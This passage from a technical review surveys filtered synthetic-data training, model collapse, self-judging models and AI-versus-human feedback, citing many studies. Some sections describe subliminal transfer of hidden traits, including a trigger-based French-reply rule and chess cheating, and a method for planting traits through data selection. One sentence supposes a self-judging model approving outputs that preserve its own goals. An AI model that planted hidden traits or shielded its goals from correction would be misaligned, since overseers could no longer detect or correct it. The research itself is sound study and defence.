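The number of errors a filter repair removes is a poor measure of how much it helps the model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on multiplication with a checker that accepted two kinds of wrong answer, one that was the same for every question and one that varied between questions. They compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the shared answer left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the varied ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate.

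The shared answer did more harm because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Each reward for that answer made it more likely on other questions, where the checker also accepted it. When the checker accepted a wrong answer on only a few questions, its rejections on the others tended to suppress that answer. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. Still, a developer with time to fix only some of a filter's errors should probably start with those the current model repeats across many prompts.

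## Lost variety, hidden traits and repeated rounds

Finetuning on filtered outputs can harm a model even when an audit finds no bad outputs among those the classifier accepted. The accepted outputs may be less varied than the generator's full set of outputs, or they may pass on a trait that nobody can see in the text.

### How selection narrows the data

Suppose a generator writes half its answers as paragraphs and half as lists, all of them good. The filter accepts 90% of the paragraphs but only 60% of the lists, so 1,000 outputs yield 450 accepted paragraphs and 300 accepted lists. A model that imitates these exactly will write paragraphs 60% of the time. Its next 1,000 outputs yield 540 accepted paragraphs and 240 accepted lists, which moves the split to 69/31. Each round multiplies the odds of a paragraph by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5:

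| Rounds | Paragraphs | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

Precision is 100% in every round, so it can't be used to detect the drift. Counting paragraphs and lists before and after filtering would reveal the drift without human labels.

The later rows assume the filter keeps rejecting 40% of the lists. A model that learned exactly which lists the filter accepts would stop drifting after one round. But a style is probably easier to learn than that, so some drift should continue.

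Few experiments measure how varied a language model's outputs are after filtered finetuning, and the evidence is mixed. When West and colleagues tightened their filter, the share of diverse statements rose, but in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT's outputs became less varied during training.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered the outputs of a model that generates images of handwritten digits. They kept the top 10% of images for each digit so that the easiest digits wouldn't dominate the training set. They think the filter still rejected too many of the harder variants, which would help explain why the images stopped improving. They also cite a 2024 proof by Ferbach and colleagues that repeated selection by a reward eventually leaves only the highest-reward outputs.

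### Losing the hard prompts

A strict filter can also leave hard prompts with no accepted outputs, as in the earlier example, where the filter removed 48% of them. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that even a filter that measures every error exactly can favour prompts the model already answers well.

They study linear regression, in which each answer is a number. The model's answer is its usual estimate plus some random variation, and the filter accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the truth. Suppose the usual estimate is off by 0.1 on an easy question and by 1 on a hard one, and the filter accepts answers within 0.2 of the truth:

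| Standard deviation of the random variation | Accepted, easy question | Accepted, hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 0% |
| 1 | 16% | 10% |

When there is little variation, every accepted answer is to the easy question, which the model already had almost right. More variation wastes more candidates, but over a third of the accepted answers are then to hard questions. Sheen and Zhou find that an intermediate amount of variation gives the lowest error. They compare variation to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's outputs are.

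### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data with no visible connection to that trait. They named this subliminal learning. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction that comes before the user's message, tells a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, with up to ten more.
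3. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student model, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, has supervised finetuning on the remaining outputs without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student often picked owls. A content filter could not have prevented this, since every accepted output was a valid list of numbers. The effect was consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

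*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 25,800 number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A student finetuned by updating all its parameters named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student finetuned with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model's weights, did so 87% of the time. The 87% is close to a worst case because the researchers reported each student's result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer.

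With 500,000 sequences, the fully finetuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats, so the 3% doesn't mean that full finetuning is safe. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, partly because it faded when the add-on was very small or very large, but they had used the same learning rate for every size. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference most strongly.

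Other limits have stronger support. Nief and colleagues found that one student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% of the time with an empty system prompt. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the effect was meaningful in only one of four models, and it did not appear for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans.

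Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The teacher's system prompt shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the teacher and student usually need to share a base model.

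### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A fondness for cats is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more consequential traits:

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 44.1% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | French for 23.5% of female names | 0.0% for male names |
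| Cheats at chess | 100,000 number sequences | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the text alone. Most filtered pipelines train only on text. When Dubiński and colleagues used only text, the French rule needed 4.5 million sequences and reached at most 17.0%.

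The letter-counting result is more relevant to filtered pipelines because that student trained on ordinary text, from which the researchers had removed prompts and answers with words related to counting letters or spelling. A control student trained on the untaught model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%, so the gain came from the teacher. The skill did not transfer to Nemotron, which has a different base model and scored 9.8% before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% after.

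Summaries can transmit a trait too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in eight more finetuning tasks, including summarising news stories.

When a model is trained on its own outputs, the generator and student always share a base model, so they meet the shared-base condition for subliminal learning, although the student will mostly pick up traits it already has. The risk of passing on hidden traits is greater if the generator has had extra finetuning or a special system prompt. OpenAI's deliberative alignment relies on such a difference, because the generator sees the safety policy and the student doesn't. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a special case of this technique, which trains a model to behave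 as if it still had the prompt.

### Traits from selection alone

A filter can introduce a trait even if nobody with that trait wrote the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced a method for this that selects from existing preference labels. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls", shifts a model towards the preferred response:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, s)}{\pi(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}$$

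Suppose the model is twice as likely to write the preferred response as the rejected one, and three times as likely with the owl prompt. The score is then log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. For one dataset, Feng, Springer and colleagues kept only the top 5% of pairs with positive scores. Training on pairs selected this way can make a model write about owls more often, even though the people who wrote the responses didn't intend this.

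These researchers selected for owls on purpose. An ordinary quality filter also has incidental preferences, but it is unclear how often they produce a noticeable effect of this kind.

Hu and colleagues developed a way to look for hidden traits before training. It searches for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable. In theory this recovers the teacher's own prompt s\*, because the expected loss under any prompt s is:

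$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(\pi(\cdot \mid x, s^*)) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, s))\big]$$

As with SFT on accepted outputs, only the KL term can shrink, and it is zero when s is the teacher's prompt. The search is approximate in practice, but on number sequences it identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best existing method succeeded in seven runs, and the others in none. The search also worked on pairs that researchers had selected with the owl method. However, a single prompt may capture only a dataset's strongest effect, and the team tested only datasets in which researchers had planted traits.

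### Model collapse with an imperfect filter

Model collapse usually means that a model gets worse as it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Without a filter, each round can add new errors to those from earlier rounds. Yi and colleagues asked whether an imperfect filter prevents this.

In their analysis, a model estimates some unknown quantities from a small amount of real data. It then generates new data from its estimate, a filter rejects data that doesn't fit the filter's own estimate, and the model trains on the rest. After one round, the model's expected squared error has three parts:

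$$\text{error} = V_{\text{new}} + V_{\text{old}} + b^2$$

V_new is the noise from training on a limited number of accepted outputs, so it shrinks as that number grows. V_old is what remains of the original model's random error after filtering. The bias b is the systematic error that the filter's mistakes introduce.

The same filter can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose filtering cuts the original random error to a quarter, V_new is 0.2 and b is 1. A weak model's error falls from 4 to 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2, while a stronger model's error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.45. This trade-off is gradual, unlike the abrupt breakdown point in *Beyond Model Collapse*.

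Over many rounds, the model moves towards the filter's estimate. If θ_k is the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c is the filter's, then for some ρ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

The noise disappears in the long run if the number of accepted outputs keeps growing. Suppose the truth is 10, the filter's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. The table shows the distance from the truth for three starting estimates:

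| Rounds | Start at 7 | Start at 14 | Start at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.9 |
| Many | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model that starts at 7 happens to pass through the right answer before drifting away from it. A stricter filter would make all three models converge sooner, but still at 11.

The experiments with digits fit this pattern. The generator started with 500 real images, while the strongest filter had trained on 60,000. With that filter, the generator's image-quality score improved to 21.17 over 40 rounds (lower is better), close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker filters, the images stopped improving early or got worse, and without a filter they got much worse.

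Yi and colleagues also finetuned a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, each time keeping the 12.5% that shared the most words with professional ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while a version trained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its starting score. This is weaker support for the theory, because they used the same measure of word overlap to select the training data and grade the model.

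Sheen and Zhou studied repeated rounds with a filter that accepts answers within some tolerance of the truth. If the tolerance is small enough compared with the random variation in the model's answers, the model's original error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. If the tolerance is large, the error can't fall quickly.

Their results for a single round show why a stricter threshold isn't always better. When training can change every parameter, halving the tolerance can cut the squared error left over from the original model by a factor of about 16. If some parameters are frozen, their errors remain and affect which outputs pass the filter. Tightening the threshold may then lower the error at first but raise it as fewer examples remain.

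### A model that judges itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both generator and judge. They started with Llama 2 70B and finetuned it on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,775 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The improved model then generated and graded the data for the next round:

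| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the starting examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model seemed to improve at both writing and judging, but most of the gain in judging came from training on grading examples that the researchers had kept only if they matched human rankings. This training raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added another three points.

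The gain in writing is also hard to assess, because the win rates came from GPT-4's judgments and responses more than doubled in length. LLM judges often favour longer answers, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gain. Their human evaluation was only preliminary.

Simple filtering didn't work in this experiment. When the researchers instead added 11,254 responses with perfect scores to the supervised finetuning data, the model won 29% of comparisons with the original finetuned model and lost 30%. Improvement seems to have required the rejected responses, as did much of the gain in SLiC-HF.

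Later results with self-judging are mixed. Lee and Liang trained a model on mathematics solutions, and it improved when it kept only those that passed its own repeated checks. In Zhou's experiment, the model accepted more and more of its own answers without becoming more accurate.

### Amplified faults and added information

The main objection to self-judging is that a model may make the same mistakes when judging outputs as when generating them. If it tends to give the wrong date for an event, it will probably also accept that date when grading. If it accepts the wrong date more often than the right one, each round of finetuning makes the error more common. In the worst case, a model with goals of its own could approve outputs that preserve those goals, though these experiments don't test for that.

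Selection adds information whenever the filter can detect something about quality that the generator's probabilities don't already reflect. Unit tests and answer keys can do this, as can an image classifier trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator. A model may also be better at checking an answer than at writing one, though this isn't guaranteed. In the eigenvalue experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse*, selecting by the model's own confidence didn't help.

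Filtering multiplies the odds that an output is good by the ratio of the filter's true positive rate (TPR) to its false positive rate (FPR). Zhou's figures imply that the judge accepted nearly every correct answer throughout, so this ratio fell from about 1.5 to 1.1 as the judge's FPR rose from 65% to 91%. At a ratio of 1, filtering improves accuracy no more than choosing outputs at random.

A filter can add information overall and still amplify one particular fault. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, 45% contain assorted errors and 5% contain a mistake that the filter shares. The filter accepts 90% of good outputs, 10% of those with assorted errors and 95% of those with the shared mistake. If the model imitates the accepted outputs exactly and these rates stay fixed, its outputs change as follows:

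| Rounds | Good | Assorted errors | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| 2 | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 20 | 77% | 0% | 23% |

The early gains come from removing the assorted errors. After that, the shared mistake slowly displaces good outputs, because the filter accepts it slightly more often than it accepts them. If the filter accepted the mistake slightly less often, the mistake would eventually become rare instead.

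Almost all of the improvement comes in the first two rounds, so a developer who stops there loses little. Removing the shared mistake requires information the filter lacks, such as a source document or a correction from someone who recognises the error.

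## How filtered pipelines compare with human feedback

The main reason to keep paying for human feedback is that people can supply corrections that a filter cannot. A fair test of whether it is worth the price would compare a run trained on human feedback with one trained on filtered outputs, using the same base model, prompts, training method and budget. People would then judge the outputs without knowing which run produced them.

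Each condition rules out a misleading result. If the prompts differ, one dataset may produce a better model because its prompts are better. If the training methods differ, the gap may come from whether they use rejected outputs, which made a large difference in SLiC-HF. Comparing equal numbers of labels instead of equal spending hides the main advantage of cheap labels. An LLM that judges the finished models may also favour the same kinds of outputs as the LLM that labelled the training data. The closest studies each miss at least one of these conditions, and none directly compares RLHF with filtering followed by SFT.

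### The first direct test

Anthropic replaced some human labels with automatic ones in *Constitutional AI* (2022). As Liu, Shi and Sun describe the method, a helpful model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against a list of written principles and revises it. The revised answers are then used for supervised finetuning. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, an AI evaluator picks one, and a reward model can learn from these choices.

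The automatic labels replaced human judgements of harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. The finished model beat one trained only with SFT, but Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't compare the two kinds of label directly.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared training on human labels with training on AI labels for summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took pairs of outputs that people had already compared and had Google's PaLM 2 Large compare them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM's, then used each to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra Small with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

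PaLM's labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one output and 40% for the other, averaged over both orders of presentation. Three people then ranked the finished models' outputs for each test prompt. The adjusted columns estimate what the win rates would have been if the outputs had been equally long:

| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
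| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They rated 64% of the SFT model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on AI labels.

The methods tied on summaries and helpfulness, but there could still be a small difference between them. The human evaluations covered about 2,000 sets of responses in total, and a comparison based on 500 sets would have a margin of error of about four points. An LLM judge also helped choose the final version of every model, including those trained on human feedback.

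This is still a strong study by the standard above. The prompts, training outputs, base model and algorithm were the same, and people judged the results. Only the budget was unequal, since the human labels would have cost about eleven times as much. This favoured human feedback, so a tie is a good result for the cheaper labels.

Reward models trained on human labels, however, predicted new human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks (79.3% versus 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% versus 67.8% on helpfulness and 72.1% versus 69.7% on harmlessness). From these accuracies alone, a developer would have expected human feedback to do better on every task. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how useful it is in training.

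"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also tested a labeller no larger than the model in training. This labeller, PaLM 2 Extra Small, agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, against 78.0% for the large version. When the two summaries swapped places, it still chose the same position 56% of the time. Even so, raters preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large labeller, a difference that could be chance. Averaging over both orders probably removed much of the position bias and left a weak but useful signal, which fits the evidence that training tolerates a lot of random error.

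These experiments tested automatic labelling, not filtering. The labeller's ability to tell better outputs from worse ones should carry over to filtering, since any filter needs it. The results can't show how many prompts the filter's threshold would leave without an example, or how much worse a model would get from imitating the bad outputs that pass.

In a variant closer to filtering, the small labeller scored each output from 1 to 10, and the score served directly as the reward. Raters preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpfulness. Adding a cutoff would turn the scorer into a filter, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

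### Gains from a stronger model

When a strong model labels the outputs of a weak one, the weak model may improve only because it is learning from a better model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that many open models had learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and were then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4.

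They used the same prompts, from a public collection of chatbot conversations, to finetune several base models in three ways:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4's preference labels.
3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The second method beat the first by more than 10 percentage points for most base models, but the third, which used no preference labels, matched or beat the second for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

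GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the test, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. That makes the success of plain imitation more convincing. However, the study used no human labels or raters, so it provides no direct evidence about RLHF.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation using a simulation with 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave better results than learning from accurate comparisons of the student's own answers, because the student rarely produced a good answer to reinforce. A filter has the same limitation. If the judge is much stronger than the generator, it is also worth trying to have the judge write the answers.

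Learning from a stronger model can't explain all of Lee and colleagues' results, because in the direct-scoring variant for helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same model that training started from. It could explain more of the gain on summaries. The SFT model there had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the finished models' summaries to the Reddit users' about 80% of the time. A version trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large's own summaries would have shown how much the preference labels added.

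Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that human preference labels are also unnecessary. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, especially when they have hundreds to write, so human preferences can improve on human demonstrations. West and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their student model did better when trained on strictly filtered model outputs than on human-written statements.

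### Spending the same amount on each

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic feedback at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of labels. They finetuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on helpfulness and summarisation, using SFT on the preferred outputs followed by DPO on the pairs. The SFT stage is a simple filtered pipeline because it discards the rejected output in each pair.

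Human-labelled examples were priced at $1.30 each. For the synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote each prompt and a pair of outputs, and a 32-billion-parameter judge voted 32 times on each pair. These examples cost about $0.01 each for helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Most of the synthetic data's benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got worse. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, as more of its responses stopped mid-sentence. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

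Small amounts of human data could even do harm. Qwen-2.5-7B could already summarise fairly well, and its win rate changed as follows:

| Human-labelled summary pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can disrupt an existing skill before there is enough data to improve on it.

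The study matches budgets well but doesn't hold the prompts or the outputs fixed. The human-labelled summaries came from data that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Training began by imitating the preferred outputs, so older and weaker summaries would put the human data at a disadvantage even if the labels were perfect. Sharma and colleagues identified the same problem, except that here the weaker teacher supplied the human-labelled outputs. Weaker outputs may also explain why human data caught up only on helpfulness, where the best human source was a dataset from 2025. Paying people to label the synthetic pairs would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the outputs.

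An LLM also judged the finished models. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

The synthetic data could probably cost even less. The judge accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. It voted 32 times on each pair, and on average 92% of those votes agreed with the majority, so many fewer votes might have given nearly the same labels.

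The human datasets also differed greatly. One infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Lee and colleagues had tried the same dataset and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after adjusting for length. A comparison between human and automatic feedback can therefore depend heavily on which human data researchers choose.

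### Noise and bias

According to a common rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* describes this trade-off for comparing finished models, where the expected squared error of an estimate is:

$$\text{error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here b is the bias, σ² is the variance of one label and n is the number of labels. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 55% of the time. An estimate from 100 human labels has a standard error of five points. A judge that overrates A by five points is just as far off on average, and it is still five points off after a million comparisons. With 400 human labels the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and human evaluation is clearly better.

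If the rule is right, AI labels should work better at small budgets and human labels at large ones. Banerjee and colleagues' results on helpfulness fit this prediction, but the synthetic data could also have stopped helping because a single small model generated all of it.

The claim about consistency holds for large judges but not for small ones. When the order of the two responses was swapped, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position 18% of the time, compared with 56% for the smallest version. People are noisy judges too, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

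The claim that human labels have little bias is much weaker. Lambert lists several biases that pass from preference data into models, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user's beliefs. People can also judge an answer largely by how it begins. Collecting more labels doesn't remove biases like these when most labelers share them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a real preference, because people often make up an opinion when asked. In two datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency skewed the labels in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

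Human labels also appear unbiased by definition if a researcher measures bias as disagreement with people. This measure is reasonable when the aim is to please the labelers, but less so when the aim is to give correct answers or to serve users who are unlike the labelers.

AI and human labels seem to share at least one bias, toward longer outputs. Lee and colleagues found that summaries averaged 164 characters after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels, up from 132 for the SFT model. Adjusting for length lowered both win rates by 12 points.

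### Combining human and automatic labels

Lee and colleagues found no sign of a gain from combining human and AI labels. When they trained a reward model on both, the resulting summaries beat the SFT model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Banerjee and colleagues tried mixing human and synthetic data at a fixed budget of $13,000. Synthetic examples are so cheap that spending 95% of the money on human data still gives almost seven synthetic helpfulness examples for every human one. Even at 99%, human examples are in the minority. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure datasets. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B won 72% of the time with its best synthetic data and 59% with its best human data, but only 52% to 56% with mixtures.

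Human labels have helped more when they guide the automatic ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million to train reward models. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, equal to less than 2% of the number kept.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. Annotators labelled some pairs carefully, and a reward model trained on LLM-labelled pairs then predicted their choices. The pipeline retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unlabelled pool for each wrong prediction, but only one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. A group of LLMs labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. This concentrated the new labels where the reward model was weakest.

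The second stage needed no new human labels. Researchers checked the remaining public pairs with two reward models, the best one so far and one trained only on human-verified labels, and sent some doubtful cases to the LLMs. They also tested whether reversing the labels on rejected pairs would make those pairs useful.

Liu and colleagues then compared the first stage with a version that had no human guidance. After eight rounds, the reward models' average benchmark scores were:

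| Guidance | Filtered pairs | Filtered pairs plus reversed ones |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs and a reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Human labels as well | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Without filtering, the score was 72.2, so automatic filtering helped a little and human guidance helped considerably more. People also checked a sample of labels from the second stage, and agreed with 86% of those it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two older reward models did the same job, the figures were 71% and 60%.

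The type of human labelling made a large difference. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When the labellers also had LLM-written notes on what to look for, the score rose to 72.1, and when they could also use search engines and AI assistants, it reached 74.2. Most of the benefit of the "human" labels came from people working with automatic tools, so the experiment doesn't show that unaided human judgement is better than a model's.

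The poor result for LLMs working alone is also puzzling. Liu and colleagues combined the votes of all the LLMs they had used, and this panel averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as their main reward model. A panel that accurate should be able to clean a dataset. Much public preference data already has LLM labels, so perhaps another round of similar labels added little information.

The reward models improved the language models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks after supervised finetuning alone, 34.4 after reinforcement learning with the better of two older reward models, and 40.9 after reinforcement learning with the main one.

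A statistical correction is another way to use a small number of human labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start with the DPO loss on a large set of AI labels. They then use a smaller set that has both kinds of label to estimate how far the AI labels distort that loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\text{AI label}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

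N and n are the sizes of the two sets. The weight w adjusts for differences between the generators that wrote the outputs in each set, and it is 1 if the same generator wrote both. Suppose a model's loss is 0.50 on the large set, and on the smaller set it is 0.52 with the AI labels and 0.64 with the human labels. The loss is 0.12 too low with the AI labels, so the corrected loss is 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62.

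The more often the judge agrees with people, the fewer human labels the method needs. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, one term depends on the number of human labels divided by the rate at which the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of pairs, 1,000 human labels reduce that term as much as 4,000 would if they always disagreed.

They tested the correction on a small model that completes film reviews, with the aim of making them positive. They reversed 40% of the labels and then restored the correct ones for a fifth of the pairs:

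| Training | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | 83.9% |
| DPO with the correction | 93.3% |
| DPO with every label correct | 96.1% |

The correction recovered most of the loss, but the test was easy because Xia and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. They also used GPT-4o mini in place of human labelers. A judge that prefers long answers would be a more realistic test, particularly if long answers were rare in the human-labeled set.

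### Differences between tasks

Human preference labels are least useful where a program can check the answer, and a judge trained on them may even be less accurate there than a reasoning model. On pairs of answers to coding problems, Liu and colleagues' main reward model picked the correct one 78.6% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, did so every time. The reward model did better on knowledge questions, scoring 76.6% to o3-mini's 67.5%. Liu, Shi and Sun note that checkable rewards don't directly measure other things users want, such as tone, style and safety, and they expect developers to use these rewards alongside human feedback.

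Automatic feedback compares best with human feedback on tasks with a written policy. Lee and colleagues' automatic feedback scored 88% on harmlessness, against 76% for human feedback, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards scored 97.1, against 91.7 for human safety data. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a model can be harmless by refusing to answer, and Lee and colleagues, unlike OpenAI, didn't report needless refusals for this task. In both cases the automatic judge may have done better because it applied the same instructions every time, whereas human labelers have to interpret them.

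Matters of taste have no such instructions. In the fairest comparison, automatic and human labels tied on summaries and everyday helpfulness. In the comparison that matched budgets, automatic labels did better until the developer could afford thousands of human ones. Taste also varies between people. Liu, Shi and Sun describe PRISM, a dataset built to study this variation, with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Both a single judge with a single prompt and a reward model that averages the choices of a few dozen contractors will tend to apply one standard to everyone.

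Expert judgement is the hardest case to assess because none of these comparisons used specialists such as doctors or lawyers as labelers. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Liu and colleagues saw gains when annotators could look things up, which suggests that knowledge matters more than simply having a human annotator. A developer who can't afford experts to label the training data may still need a few hundred expert labels for the reference sample.
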